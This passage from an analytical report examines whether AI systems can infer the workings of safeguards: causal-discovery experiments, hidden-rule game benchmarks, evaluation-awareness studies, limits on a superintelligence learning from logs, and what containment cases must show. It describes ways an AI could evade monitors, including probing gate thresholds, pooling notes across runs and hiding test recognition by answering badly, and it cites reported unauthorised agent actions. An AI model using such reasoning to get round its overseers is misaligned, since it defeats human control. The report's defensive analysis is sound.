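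The prediction didn't depend on those arrows. Suppose the frequency is $2T + 3C$, where $T$ is temperature and $C$ is conductivity. Anyone who knows both values for the second crystal can calculate its frequency, whether temperature affects conductivity, conductivity affects temperature, or neither. But if someone raises the temperature by one unit, the frequency rises by 2 if conductivity stays the same, and by 5 if each unit of temperature also adds a unit of conductivity. The equation is correct in both cases, but it isn't enough to predict the effect of the intervention.

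Results with a weaker model, GPT-5-mini, fit this explanation. On four-variable graphs, the model normally predicted 48% of frequencies correctly. A hidden disturbance that affected only the other properties made little difference to its predictions, though the graphs it produced got worse. When the disturbance could affect the frequency itself, correct predictions fell to between 26% and 40%.

It is less clear why GPT-5.2 left out the other arrows. Some may have been impossible to infer, because Markov equivalent graphs fit the same correlations. The model may also have stopped looking once it could predict the frequency, and the scores fit either explanation. Quadrupling the number of measurements did not change recall, but adding interventions to the first five measurements more than doubled it. Correct predictions also fell from 90% to 80%, a difference of about five trials in fifty that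 could be partly chance.

Interventions without earlier measurements produced the worst graphs. Yang and colleagues think observations have to narrow down the possibilities first. Their interventions are also harder to interpret than those in the alarm example, because adjusting a property shifts its baseline but leaves its other causes in place.

The team then gave GPT-5-mini the results of a well-chosen series of interventions instead of letting it choose its own. On four-variable graphs, correct predictions rose from 48% to 90%, but the F1 score fell from 0.79 to 0.73. Experiments that a model didn't choose can therefore be more useful to it than Geng and colleagues' yoked results suggest, at least for prediction.

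GPT-5-mini often stopped too early, typically leaving about half of its interventions unused. When it failed, its final theory tended to contradict measurements it had already collected. Making it check the theory against its own data once before answering raised the share of correct predictions from 48% to 60%.

### One explanation where several would fit

One can avoid contradicting one's own data, but more than one theory may fit all of it. McCormick (2026) argues in *Position* that language models tend to turn several possible explanations into a single fluent account, which readers will take to be better supported than it is. He calls this *narrative collapse*.

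His example is Gregor Mendel's work on peas. Mendel crossed round yellow peas with wrinkled green ones, then crossed the hybrids with each other. On average, 9 in 16 of the next generation are round and yellow, 3 are round and green, 3 are wrinkled and yellow, and 1 is wrinkled and green. Mendel's rules of inheritance predict these proportions, but so does a rule that ignores the parents and gives each pea a 3/4 chance of being round and, independently, a 3/4 chance of being yellow.

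Crossing the hybrids with wrinkled green peas can show which rule is right, but counting more peas of that generation can't. Mendel's rules predict equal numbers of all four types from this cross, while the other rule still predicts that 9 in 16 will be round and yellow.

McCormick proves that if two mechanisms fit the observations equally well but imply different answers to a question, any method that gives a single answer each time will be wrong at least half the time under one of them. The data look the same under both mechanisms, so how often the method gives each answer doesn't depend on which mechanism is true. If it gives the first answer at least half the time, it is wrong at least half the time when the second is true. A model can avoid this only by reporting both answers or by finding evidence that distinguishes between them.

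Scientists make the same mistake. Many long blamed epidemics on bad air, and the theory predicted outbreaks quite well because foul smells and contaminated water occur in the same places. McCormick thinks language models make the problem worse because they produce such accounts quickly and in large numbers. He doesn't measure how often they do it and says the rate is an open empirical question that will depend on the model, the prompt and the task.

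One objection is that a model can reasonably choose the simplest explanation. McCormick replies that preferring simplicity is itself an assumption, so the model should state it and say what would show it to be wrong. The assumption is risky for a defended system because the simplest explanation of an uneventful log does not include a backup.

In CausaLab, GPT-5.2's own experiments on four-variable graphs left an average of about 3.6 candidate models, by the researchers' measure, but it had to answer with just one graph. Its graphs were still nearly always right, with an average F1 score of 0.96. A model can therefore do well by guessing among the remaining candidates, if its guesses suit the way the researchers built the problems. But someone who sees only the final graph can't tell which arrows the model deduced and which it guessed.

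### Games with hidden rules

Models have improved fastest at experimenting. *DiG-bench* (Battleday, Sandbrink and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 70 text games that don't reveal their rules or goals. The player sees a short string of characters, presses a key and sees what changes. In one game, lilies grow only on the graves of roses. In another, knaves, who normally lie, tell the truth when knights outnumber them. Many games include a sandbox where players can experiment without using up their limited moves.

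Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, the strongest model in the August 2026 results, won 50 of the games, and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro won 18. When the researchers gave Gemini a short summary of each game's rules, with no strategy advice, it won 69 and almost stopped using the sandbox. Gemini could apply the rules well but had trouble discovering them. A leaked design document could help a model just as much if it couldn't work out a safeguard for itself.

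At least one person won each game on their first attempt. This standard is demanding because it combines the successes of many players, most of them keen on puzzles. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote in his newsletter, Import AI (2026), that models succeeded only 20% of the time on the hardest tier. He guessed that they would match people on the benchmark by the middle of 2027.

The scores rose within weeks. In *Schema*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on the 21 public games. It won 11, 16 or 19 with the basic set-up, depending on how much reasoning they allowed, and 19, 20 or 21 with a more elaborate set-up called Schema. These results don't cover the other 49 games, which are private.

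Scores on ARC-AGI-3, a similar benchmark with visual games, rose even faster. Every frontier model scored below 1% when the benchmark launched in March (Buntz, 2026, *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark*). ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that by September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the standard set-up, in which it keeps notes, and 99.9% with one that also preserves its hidden reasoning between requests. Much of the remaining difficulty was evidently keeping track of what the model had already worked out.

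Schema helps differently, by having the model write its theory of the game as a program that predicts the result of every action. The software then replays everything that has happened so far and lists the wrong predictions. The model can search for a plan inside its program without making any moves in the real game. When it carries out the plan, the software stops it at the first result the program didn't predict.

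Zeng and colleagues removed these features one at a time and tested Claude Opus 4.8 on the ten hardest public ARC-AGI-3 games. It scored 72.9% with the full system, 62.3% without the replay check, 58.8% when it wrote its theory in prose, and 52.4% when the software didn't stop it after a wrong prediction. In one game, refuelling stations work only once. The model that wasn't stopped assumed it could reuse them, carried on for 42 moves after its first wrong prediction, went back to an empty station and ran out of energy.

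Checking a theory against past observations corrects the fault that Yang and colleagues found in GPT-5-mini, but it can't show whether the theory holds in situations the model has never met. A program that reproduces an entire record may still be wrong about the next level. Schema can recover from such errors because the games allow some mistakes. At the lowest of the three reasoning settings, GPT-6 Astra lost 34 lives over the 21 public games with Schema and 96 with the basic set-up. The game scores therefore don't show how well a model would do against a safeguard it can test only once or can only watch.

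### Recognising a test

Evaluation awareness is a more passive skill. A model that decides whether it is being tested is inferring something about its overseers, usually from only the text in front of it. Researchers measure this skill by showing models transcripts of tests and of real use and asking them which is which.

The usual measure is the *AUROC* (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). It is the probability that a randomly chosen test gets a higher score than a randomly chosen real conversation, with ties counting as half. Suppose a model gives three tests scores of 1.0, 0.8 and 0.4, and two real conversations scores of 0.6 and 0.2. There are six ways to pair a test with a real conversation, and the test scores higher in five, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 on average, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

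Needham and colleagues made the first systematic measurements in 2025, using 1,000 transcripts from 61 sources. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) reports that the nine frontier models in the Needham study reached an AUROC of up to 0.83 overall and up to 0.95 on *agentic* transcripts, in which a model uses tools to carry out a task.

Li and colleagues built a newer benchmark with 413 transcripts from tests and 333 from real use. They wrote 20 questions that ask in different ways whether a transcript comes from a test, and chose up to five for each model because a question that works well for one model can work badly for another. A transcript's score is the share of those questions the model answers with "test". Across 12 models, the AUROC ranged from 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.89 for Claude Opus 4.6. In each of the three commercial families, the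 newest model did best.

A question that mentions tests may make a model more likely to answer "test". Li and colleagues use the AUROC mainly because it depends only on how the scores are ranked, so it doesn't change if the question raises every score by the same amount. They acknowledge that the question might raise some scores more than others, which the AUROC wouldn't correct for.

The AUROC also doesn't measure how often a model's flags would be correct in practice, because that depends on how common tests are. Suppose the scores for tests and for real conversations follow bell curves of equal width, and the AUROC is 0.89. A threshold that catches half of all tests will also flag about 4% of real conversations. If 100 of every 10,000 conversations are tests, the model catches 50 of them and wrongly flags about 410 real conversations, so about one flag in nine is correct.

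Li and colleagues treat their results as an upper limit on what models would detect, since a model that can't recognise a test when asked is unlikely to do so unprompted. This assumes that models answer honestly, which nobody has tested here. A model could hide the ability by deliberately answering badly.

Language models seldom say they suspect a test unless asked. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, gave six open models 1,000 prompts from an honesty benchmark. For every model, at least 93.9% of the answers contained no sign that it suspected a test. The researchers also found a place in each model where its internal activations, the numbers it computes as it reads a prompt, separated benchmark prompts from real conversations with an AUROC above 0.7.

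The strength of the internal signal was barely related to whether a model mentioned a test, so an overseer who reads only a model's output could miss a distinction that the model makes internally. Mentions did become more common when the researchers artificially strengthened the signal in four of the models. The signal may partly reflect style, because the benchmark prompts differed in style from the real conversations.

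### Format or purpose

The same question applies to the other measurements. Tests often look different from real requests, with multiple-choice answers or unusually tidy wording, so a model could sort the transcripts by appearance rather than purpose, just as the digit-reading networks relied on colour instead of shape.

Li and colleagues found one such shortcut when they had six models judge real-use transcripts generated by each of the six. Every judge rated the transcripts from Claude Opus 4.5 as the least test-like. Which model wrote a transcript accounted for about 11% of the variation in scores, although it should have made no difference. Researchers who take real conversations from one model and tests from another could therefore mistake sensitivity to writing style for evaluation awareness.

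In *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, Nayan, Kumar and colleagues (2026) studied whether 37 open models could tell tests from real requests by purpose rather than format. On Needham's chat transcripts, 24 of the models did better than chance, and the best reached an AUROC of 0.714, compared with 0.819 for people. The researchers then used prompts in which both tests and real requests come in benchmark style and in casual style. The best AUROC fell to 0.622, and some of the stronger models dropped to about chance. One version of Gemma 2 fell from 0.676 to 0.508. It and a version of Llama 3.1 recognised more than 90% of the benchmark-style tests, but mistook almost all the benchmark-style real requests for tests.

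Larger models appear to use more than a prompt's format. Singh and Chaudhary (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale*, asked six models with between 1 billion and about 14 billion parameters to explain their judgments. When models below 5 billion parameters gave reasons, more than 90% concerned the prompt's format or details that looked artificial, such as made-up websites. For the largest, the share was about 60%, and about 35% concerned the prompt's purpose or a benchmark the model remembered.

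A model's stated reasons may not be its real ones, so Singh and Chaudhary also measured which words in a prompt affected the model's judgment of whether it was a test. In the smaller of two Phi-3 models, 5% of the words and symbols accounted for about 70% of the effect, compared with about 45% in the larger. They also took prompts that models had confidently identified as tests and rewrote them to look more like real requests. This changed the judgment in 59.5% of cases for the smaller model and 48% for the larger.

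All these models are much smaller than current frontier models. The trend suggests that frontier models rely less on format, but Li and colleagues' benchmark, which covers frontier models, doesn't separate format from purpose in this way.

Recognising a test also doesn't fully determine how a model behaves. Nayan and colleagues gave 35 open models harmful requests, and the models complied with 18% of them on average. Compliance fell to 13% when the prompt added that a grader would assess the response, and to 12% when it added that the situation was real. Models that behave well only in tests should have complied more often when told the situation was real.

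### What recognition leaves unknown

A model that is sure it is being tested may still not know what the test measures. Suppose it has to fix a bug in a program. One grader might run the repaired program to see whether it works, while another might check whether the model tried to switch off the logging. If the task is worded the same way in both cases, the model can't tell from the text which grader it faces. It could still make a good guess from its training, which may well have included descriptions of both kinds of test.

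A model's training data can contain more information about a test than the model could get by observing the test. A model that recognises a question from GSM8K, a published set of school mathematics problems, may also recall that graders usually check only the final number. That information comes from documents about the benchmark, so it won't help with an unpublished test that only looks similar.

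What a model appears to know about a test also depends on the question. Li and colleagues asked GPT-5.4 about transcripts from two benchmarks of practical work. When they asked where the transcripts came from, it nearly always said a test. When they asked about the motive behind the same interactions, it almost never gave that answer. These answers may be consistent, because benchmark designers often copy real tasks. A high score for recognising tests therefore isn't evidence that a model understands why someone is running one.

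If testers replay real requests so exactly that a model receives the same information as in real use, even an ideal observer can't tell tests from real use better than chance, an AUROC of 0.5. Current models can recognize many existing tests because those tests differ visibly from real use.

A model that correctly recognises real use still cannot infer that nobody is watching. If the silent sampler copies a real conversation, people may read it later, even though it was never a test.

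## Whether a superintelligence could work out defences by watching

GPT-4o stopped learning after about ten examples, and GPT-5-mini stated theories that its own data contradicted. A superintelligence, meaning an AI far more capable than any person, would presumably make few such mistakes. Some people who expect it to figure out how its safeguards work also argue that it would need very little data to do so.

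### The case for learning a lot from a little

The best-known version of this argument is Yudkowsky's short story *That Alien Message* (2008). Stars across the sky brighten and dim, one each second, and the people of Earth record the pattern. After seven weeks they have 4,194,304 bits, which form one picture. More pictures follow at ten-year intervals. The average IQ on this Earth is 140, and most of its scientists work on the problem. They have to revise their physics of the senders' world after the third picture, and the fifth looks almost exactly as they predicted. They conclude that they live in a simulation and break out before the senders suspect anything.

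Yudkowsky argues that people work out only a tiny part of what their observations imply, and that even Einstein was nowhere near the limit. He claims that a superintelligence watching an apple fall through a webcam would be considering general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, by the third frame, though it might favour another explanation.

Yudkowsky accepts that one more bit can, on average, rule out at most half of the probability the observer still gives to the remaining hypotheses. This limit is very generous, because 4,194,304 bits could in principle pick out one of $2^{4{,}194{,}304}$ equally likely possibilities. But he adds that a bit carries no information about a quantity with which it has exactly zero correlation "across the probable worlds you imagine". Bayes' rule sets the same limit on what an observer can learn from a log about a silent sampler. Yudkowsky and his critics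 therefore agree that data can lack the answer, but disagree about how often this happens to an observer who knows how facts are connected.

A fact may be hard to hide from an AI because one also has to hide everything that points to it. Suppose developers train an AI only on texts that describe a flat Earth. If it learns some geometry and sees how long the noon shadows are in two Egyptian cities, it can still work out that the Earth is round and how big it is, as Eratosthenes did. If the developers remove the shadow data, the AI may find another clue.

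Information about safeguards can leak in the same way. Suppose a job advertisement describes a team of three reviewers who each read 200 requests a day. An AI that knows the service handles 30,000 requests a day can work out that the team reads at most one in fifty, which it could not learn from the request log. But no advertisement would reveal which requests the sampler will copy tomorrow if physical noise determines the selection.

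*Won't AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?*, a page in the online supplement to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that thinking can replace many experiments. A fast thinker may notice that old observations already contain the answer, find a quicker test, or run many rough tests at once. Its main example is general relativity, which astronomers tested during the solar eclipse of 1919. The page argues that careful thinkers did not need to wait for the eclipse, because general relativity already explained a drift in Mercury's orbit that Newton's theory got wrong.

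The Mercury measurements are a good example of a record that contained the answer. The two theories predicted different orbits, and astronomers had measured Mercury's position precisely enough to notice a discrepancy of about a hundredth of a degree per century. If the theories had predicted the same orbit, thinking about those measurements could not have shown which was right. Of the shortcuts on the page, a passive observer can use only rereading old data, because the others require tests, even if quick ones.

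### The falling apple

In 2023 titotal, a pseudonymous physicist, replied that footage of an apple does not contain enough information to reveal even Newton's law of gravity. According to that law, any two masses attract each other. For two 100-gram apples half a metre apart, the force is

$$F = \frac{G m_1 m_2}{r^2} = \frac{6.67 \times 10^{-11} \times 0.1 \times 0.1}{0.5^2} \approx 2.7 \times 10^{-12} \text{ newtons}$$

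The gravitational attraction between the apples would move each one little more than a nanometre in ten seconds. A light breeze pushes on an apple billions of times harder. Henry Cavendish measured the attraction between objects in a laboratory in the 1790s, but he needed a heavy lead ball, a very sensitive balance and an enclosure to keep out draughts.

The webcam would show apples that speed up at the same rate and don't approach each other. Gravity would explain this, but so would a camera in an accelerating spaceship, or a floor that pulls everything down equally. The footage also wouldn't show that gravity weakens with distance, because the Earth's pull on an apple changes by less than one part in a million over a two-metre drop. Near the end of the essay, titotal reveals that its pictures of an apple and some grass are computer graphics, made with software that used neither Newton's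 theory nor Einstein's.

The main answer from Yudkowsky's defenders is that inventing a hypothesis is different from confirming it. He claimed only that general relativity would be on the list of hypotheses. A mind that had explored mathematics for its own sake would already know about curved spaces, which Bernhard Riemann described decades before Einstein needed them. The spaceship also suggests a route to the theory, because Einstein started from the idea that someone in a closed room cannot tell gravity from acceleration, which is a case of observational equivalence. But titotal thinks a hypothesis matters only if the observer knows enough to use it, since anyone who typed at random for long enough would also produce the right equation.

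Some defenders argue that the frames contain much more than motion. Shadows show where the light comes from, and water drops on the apple bend that light. The camera suggests that somebody built it. Most conceivable laws of physics would not allow apples, let alone people to film them, so an ideal reasoner could rule out those laws before the apple moved. The computer graphics are a partial answer, because they show an apple without the physics that real apples need, but the artists who made them lived in a world with real apples.

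Guessing how a safeguard works is usually easier than confirming it. Companies publish general descriptions of their monitoring, and any engineer could suggest that a service might silently copy some requests. An AI that has thought of this still doesn't know whether the service does this or how many requests it copies.

### Limits on any reasoner

*Inference Speed is Not Unbounded*, an essay by a pseudonymous former AI researcher, separates what the data imply from what anyone could work out in a reasonable time. If you know only that someone has three siblings, and that the first is male and the second female, you can't tell the sex of the third, however intelligent you are. In other cases, as with a cipher's key, the data determine the answer but finding it would take too much computation. The essay adds that a mind has to build each new concept from earlier ones, so a mind that started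 with no knowledge could not derive a theory of gravity from three pictures.

One reader replied that such limits may be far above human ability. There is a limit to how fast a computer can multiply, but the reader wouldn't bet on all of humanity to multiply faster than a ZX81, a cheap home computer from 1981. This is a fair point about speed. The argument about starting from nothing also has little bearing on safeguards, because an AI that studied them would already have read more than any person. But general reading would not reveal the facts of a particular case, such as the sex of the third sibling.

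Chaos also limits prediction. Heninger and Johnson (2023), in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, explain that small errors grow exponentially in a chaotic system, so the length of a useful forecast grows only logarithmically with the precision of the measurements. If the error doubles every day, measuring the starting conditions a thousand times more precisely extends the forecast by about ten days, and a million times more precisely by about twenty. Heninger and Johnson think some important aspects of human behaviour are probably unpredictable for this reason, which would make people harder to manipulate. They acknowledge that nobody knows whether the brain as a whole is mostly chaotic.

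In a chaotic system, averages are easier to predict than particular events. Weather forecasts are of little use beyond about ten days, but anyone can look up how often it rains in April. Similarly, an AI might be unable to predict what one tired reviewer will decide next Thursday, yet estimate quite well how often reviewers miss things, which may be all an intruder needs.

The physicist David Wolpert proved a limit that holds even in a universe without chaos, for a predictor with unlimited computing power. Wolpert (2007), in *Physical limits of inference*, describes a predictor by two functions of $u$, the complete history of the universe. $X(u)$ is how someone has set the predictor up, including the question they are asking, and $Y(u)$ is its answer, 1 for yes and −1 for no. The predictor can infer a quantity $\Gamma$ if, for every possible value $\gamma$, there is a setup $x$ such that

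$$X(u) = x \;\Rightarrow\; \big(Y(u) = 1 \text{ if and only if } \Gamma(u) = \gamma\big)$$

Now let $\Gamma$ be the opposite of the predictor's answer, $-Y$, and ask whether $\Gamma$ equals 1. To be right, the predictor would have to answer yes exactly when it answers no. So there is something it cannot predict, whatever the laws of physics. Wolpert (2017), in *Constraints on physical reality arising from a formalization of knowledge*, calls some of these proofs "almost trivial" and describes them as extensions of the ancient paradox of the Cretan who says all Cretans are liars.

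The theorem is of little practical use to a defender. It shows that every predictor fails at something, but it doesn't rule out an AI perfectly predicting a gate that blocks scores above 0.7, because the gate works the same way whatever the AI predicts. To use the theorem, operators would have to read the AI's prediction before acting and then do the opposite. A sampler that relies on physical noise is also unpredictable, and it doesn't need access to the AI's prediction.

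### What a preference for simplicity can settle

Yudkowsky compares real reasoners with *Solomonoff induction*, an ideal method of prediction that Ray Solomonoff proposed in the 1960s. The observer treats every computer program as a possible source of the record so far and gives it a starting weight of $2^{-L}$, where $L$ is its length in bits. A program that is ten bits longer than another therefore gets about a thousandth of the weight. The observer then discards any program whose output contradicts the record.

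This method needs little data. Suppose the observer predicts each new bit by a weighted vote of the remaining programs. Whenever the majority is wrong, the observer discards at least half of the remaining weight. The weights sum to at most 1 at the start, and the true program keeps its weight of $2^{-L}$ throughout, so the observer can make at most $L$ mistakes. If a program of 10,000 bits produces the record, the observer will predict at most 10,000 bits wrongly, even if the record never ends.

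But this guarantee only covers predictions of the record, which a silent sampler doesn't affect. Suppose two programs produce the same log forever, and the one with a sampler is 20 bits longer. The ideal reasoner starts with odds of about a million to one against a sampler. Those odds never change, because both programs always predict the log correctly, so the reasoner stays almost certain that there is no sampler even if there is one.

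An observer that knows more about the world might do better, because Solomonoff's method applies to everything the observer has seen. In a world full of documents about sampling, a program that describes the whole world may need very few extra bits to give this service a sampler too, and might even need extra bits to leave the sampler out. The observer would then have learned how companies usually behave, but still couldn't tell from the log whether this company is typical.

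The ranking also depends on the programming language. A sampling rate of one in 100 is simpler than one in 128 in a language that writes numbers in decimal, but one in 128 is simpler in binary. Enough data will overcome a preference that comes from the language if the two programs being compared make different predictions, but no amount of data will overcome it if they make the same predictions.

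*From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), explains that Solomonoff induction makes the fewest mistakes on average over all computable worlds, though not necessarily in each one. No computer can run it exactly, but programs can approximate it. Theorists often treat the choice of language as irrelevant in the limit, but the report notes that it may matter in practice. The report lists incomplete knowledge and imprecise measurement among the limits on a superintelligence, but adds that we can rarely tell from such general limits whether a particular feat is possible.

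### Whether safeguards are as guessable as physics

The laws of physics may be unusually easy to guess, because their equations are short, they apply everywhere, and nobody changes them to make them harder to work out. But predicting the webcam's footage also requires a description of the camera, the room and the apple, which would probably take many more bits than the laws. An intruder needs this kind of local detail to get past a particular safeguard.

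Much of that detail is arbitrary. Suppose a safeguard has ten settings with eight options each, which makes about a billion combinations. An AI learns from public documents that, for each setting, half of all companies choose the same option. If companies choose each setting independently of the others, the AI's best guess has a $(1/2)^{10}$ chance, or about one in a thousand, of getting all ten right. That is about a million times better than a random guess, but still almost certainly wrong. If the company had bought a standard product and kept the factory settings, the AI could get all ten right in one guess.

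On the other hand, safeguards have a purpose, so an observer can infer something about them by asking what a sensible engineer would have done. This helps more with the overall design than with the settings. Bletchley's codebreakers, for example, recognised Tunny's general type from an earlier machine but needed intercepted messages to find its wheel patterns. This reasoning also helps less where engineers departed from good practice, such as by leaving a monitor running after a project ended or installing a filter backwards.

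### One plan for every candidate

An AI may not need to know which design it faces. The supplement to *If Anyone Builds It* suggests that the AI could take its ten best guesses, build something that works under all of them and "skip the tests entirely". As an example, the supplement says that engineers gave GPS satellites two clocks, one that used Einstein's theory and one that didn't.

A serious objection to any defence that relies on being unidentifiable is that an intruder may not need to identify it. The ambiguity protects the system only if the defences the intruder can't tell apart call for different plans. Suppose an intruder knows only that a gate's threshold is between 0.6 and 0.8. If they can word a harmful request so that it scores 0.5, they don't need to know more. Similarly, if some requests are copied for reading but the harm is complete before anyone could read them, the plan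 works equally well at any sampling rate.

Two defences sometimes look the same to an observer but require different plans to defeat. Suppose a monitor sends a steady stream of encrypted messages over a link to a shutdown switch. The switch could be designed to act either when it receives an alarm or when the messages stop, and the two designs look the same during normal operation. Cutting the link disables the first design but triggers the second, so an intruder who has to deal with the link can't use the same plan for both. The intruder might find a way to avoid the monitor altogether, but that could be slower or achieve less.

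A plan based on ten guesses also fails if the truth is not among them. Suppose an AI faces five safeguards, and for each one there is a 90% chance that its ten guesses include the true design. If these chances are independent, the probability that its guesses cover all five is $0.9^5$, or about 59%. The GPS engineers' solution worked partly because someone could compare the two clocks with a clock on the ground, whereas an intruder may not be able to check its guesses until its plan has succeeded or failed.

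The AI could accept some risk and choose the plan with the best average result. Discussing the apple, a commenter on *Inference Speed is Not Unbounded* argues that a superintelligence could keep millions of theories of gravity in memory, weight them by probability, and control a robot sensibly without settling on one. This works well if similar actions are best under most of the theories, as they would be for catching an apple. Otherwise, the AI needs feedback that shows which action is better.

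### When feedback shows which action is better

*Partial monitoring* is a theory of learners who make repeated choices without directly seeing how well each one turned out. In each round, the learner chooses an action while the environment chooses an outcome. Together these determine a loss and some feedback. The learner sees only the feedback, but it knows in advance what loss and feedback each combination would produce. Its *regret* is its total loss minus the total loss of the best single action in hindsight.

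Bartók, Foster and colleagues (2013), in *Partial monitoring*, showed that if there are finitely many actions and outcomes, the smallest regret that a learner can guarantee grows in one of only four ways. Their proof for adversarial environments left out some awkward cases, which Lattimore and Szepesvári (2018), in *Cleaning up the neighborhood*, later covered. The third column ignores constants and slowly growing factors:

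| Type of game | Growth over $T$ rounds | Regret after a million rounds | What the learner faces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivial | 0 | 0 | One action is always at least as good as the rest |
| Easy | $T^{1/2}$ | 1,000 | Useful feedback is cheap |
| Hard | $T^{2/3}$ | 10,000 | Useful feedback is expensive |
| Hopeless | $T$ | 1,000,000 | Feedback can't show which action is best |

The descriptions of easy and hard games follow *On the Minimax Regret in Online Ranking with Top-k Feedback* (2023).

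Lattimore and Szepesvári illustrate all four with a spam filter. The filter can label a message as spam or not spam. It loses 1 if the label is wrong, but it doesn't observe the loss. It can also answer "don't know", which always loses $c$ but reveals the correct label. If $c$ is zero, the filter can answer "don't know" every time and the game is trivial. If $c$ is positive but no more than 1/2, the game is easy, because "don't know" is a reasonable answer whenever the other two are about equally risky. If $c$ is above 1/2, the game is hard, because "don't know" is never the best answer and the filter has to accept extra loss to learn. Without the "don't know" option, the game is hopeless.

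The dividing line between hard and hopeless is a condition called *global observability*. Let $\ell_{ai}$ be the loss from action $a$ when the outcome is $i$, and let $\Phi_{ki}$ be the feedback from action $k$. To compare actions $a$ and $b$, the learner needs a function $v$ such that

$$\sum_k v(k, \Phi_{ki}) = \ell_{ai} - \ell_{bi} \quad \text{for every outcome } i$$

The learner must be able to reconstruct the difference between the two losses from the feedback its actions would give, but it doesn't have to identify the outcome. In the spam example, the difference between the two labels' losses is −1 for spam and 1 for other messages, and the feedback from "don't know" reveals which applies. Without "don't know", the learner can't reconstruct the difference, because the labels give the same feedback whether or not the message is spam.

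Even feedback that shows which action was better in each round may not be enough. One of Bartók and colleagues' examples has two actions and six outcomes, and the feedback never distinguishes the fifth outcome from the sixth. The second action is better by 3 in the fifth outcome and by 5 in the sixth. The first action is better by 5 in the first outcome. Suppose the first outcome occurs in 45% of rounds, and one of the last two in the other 55%. If it is always the fifth, the first action is better on average, by 0.6. If it is always the sixth, the second is better, by 0.5. The feedback is the same either way, so the game is hopeless.

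A gate whose threshold changes at random is more promising for an intruder. Bartók and colleagues analyse a seller who sets a price for each buyer and learns only whether the buyer accepts. The seller loses the sale if the price is too high and some of the profit if it is too low. An intruder has a similar problem if bolder requests achieve more but are more likely to be blocked. The game is hard but not hopeless, because the seller can compare two distant prices by also trying the prices between them. Bartók, Zolghadr and Szepesvári (2012), in *An adaptive algorithm for finite stochastic partial monitoring*, showed that it becomes easy under some further assumptions about the buyers. An AI that already knew how operators tend to choose thresholds might therefore make fewer requests that are blocked or achieve little.

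A passive observer has a harder task because its only feedback comes from watching. The sum in the condition then has only one term, and the observer has to work out the difference between two plans without trying either. A gate's log may be enough to compare two requests if other users have sent similar ones. But if one plan is better only when nobody copies the request, the observer can't tell from a silent sampler's log which plan to choose.

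These results also rest on two assumptions that favour the intruder. The first is that the learner knows what feedback and losses to expect in every case, whereas an intruder may not have thought of the right design. The second is that the learner can keep playing after a mistake. A regret of 1,000 is small over a million rounds, but an intruder who loses all access when first detected may get only one round.

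## What containment and monitoring can rest on

Many AI agents get far more than one round, because an agent that writes code or sends requests gets a response to each action. These responses work like experimental results, even if the agent never meant to run an experiment. If it asks for a file and gets an error, it has learned something about its permissions. Agents also don't always keep to the actions people expect. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) reports that, by mid-October 2026, OpenAI had disclosed 19 incidents in which its models ignored instructions or acted without authorisation.

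Containment means keeping an AI's effects, and often its knowledge, within set boundaries. Developers can rely on the limits of passive observation for containment only where the AI is passive. Otherwise, they have to work out what the AI's own actions could reveal to it.

### What a containment case has to show

A containment case is the developers' argument that an AI will stay within its boundaries. If the argument relies on the AI not knowing something, it has to start with which inputs the AI controls, because an AI can locate a gate's threshold as precisely with 20 requests of its own choosing as with two million ordinary ones. The inputs it controls include the content, timing and number of its requests, and anything it can get a user or another program to send.

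Developers also have to state in the case which responses the AI sees, including late ones such as a suspension a week after the request that caused it. If the gate dropped requests into a queue and the AI never learned what happened to them, it would learn nothing from sending 20 chosen requests. Few useful agents can work like that, because they need to know whether their actions succeeded. Developers can still make a response less informative. If a blocked request, a missing file and a broken connection all produce the same error after the same delay, the AI can't tell which has occurred. But an agent that can repeat the request will eventually distinguish a passing fault from a block, and honest users will find the vague errors annoying.

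Memory can matter as much as either of these. Suppose an agent searches for a threshold by halving the possible range with each request, and each run ends after five requests. One run can narrow the range to 1/32 of its original width. Later runs get no further if each starts from nothing, but four runs that can leave notes for each other can narrow it to about a millionth. Developers can't assume that separate runs stay separate. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes agents that were supposed to work alone but shared their discoveries across runs. A model trained on transcripts of its earlier runs may also retain what they revealed.

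Once developers have settled these points, they can look for two versions of the safeguard that differ in the hidden feature but give the same responses to every series of inputs the AI could send. This is harder than finding two versions that could both have produced a particular log. Gates with thresholds of 0.65 and 0.75 fail this test, because a request that scores 0.7 distinguishes them. Silent samplers with different rates pass, as long as copying has no side channel and no visible consequences. Two systems, one with a backup and one without, pass only if the AI can't make the gate fail and won't see it fail for some other reason.

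Even then, the AI's ignorance protects the system only if the two versions require different plans. The case also goes out of date easily. A new tool changes the inputs, access to a log changes the responses, and a longer memory lets the AI combine results that used to be separate.

### What a model of evasion can assume the AI knows

A threat model describes what an attacker wants, can do and knows. Models in which an AI evades monitoring often assume that it knows several things about the monitor, and some of these are much easier to learn than others:

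| Assumed knowledge | Could watching settle it? | What else could |
|---|---|---|
| That a monitor exists | Yes, if the monitor ever acts visibly | Public documents |
| How often it checks | Not if checks are silent. If they have visible consequences, the log gives only the rate at which checks succeed | Published rates, a side channel |
| What it reacts to | Partly, for actions like those in the record | Trying other actions, seeing the design |
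| Which case it will check next | Yes for a fixed schedule, but not for fresh physical randomness. A keyed cipher's past choices contain the answer, but finding it takes too much computation | Seeing the choice before acting |
| What backups exist | Not until one acts | A drill, an outage, design documents |

Defenders should usually assume that the AI knows it is being monitored, because companies often describe their monitors in public. OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring*, a page for software developers, explains that the company reviews its models' reasoning and actions and can stop a conversation when it finds a potential problem. It adds that the monitoring can miss issues.

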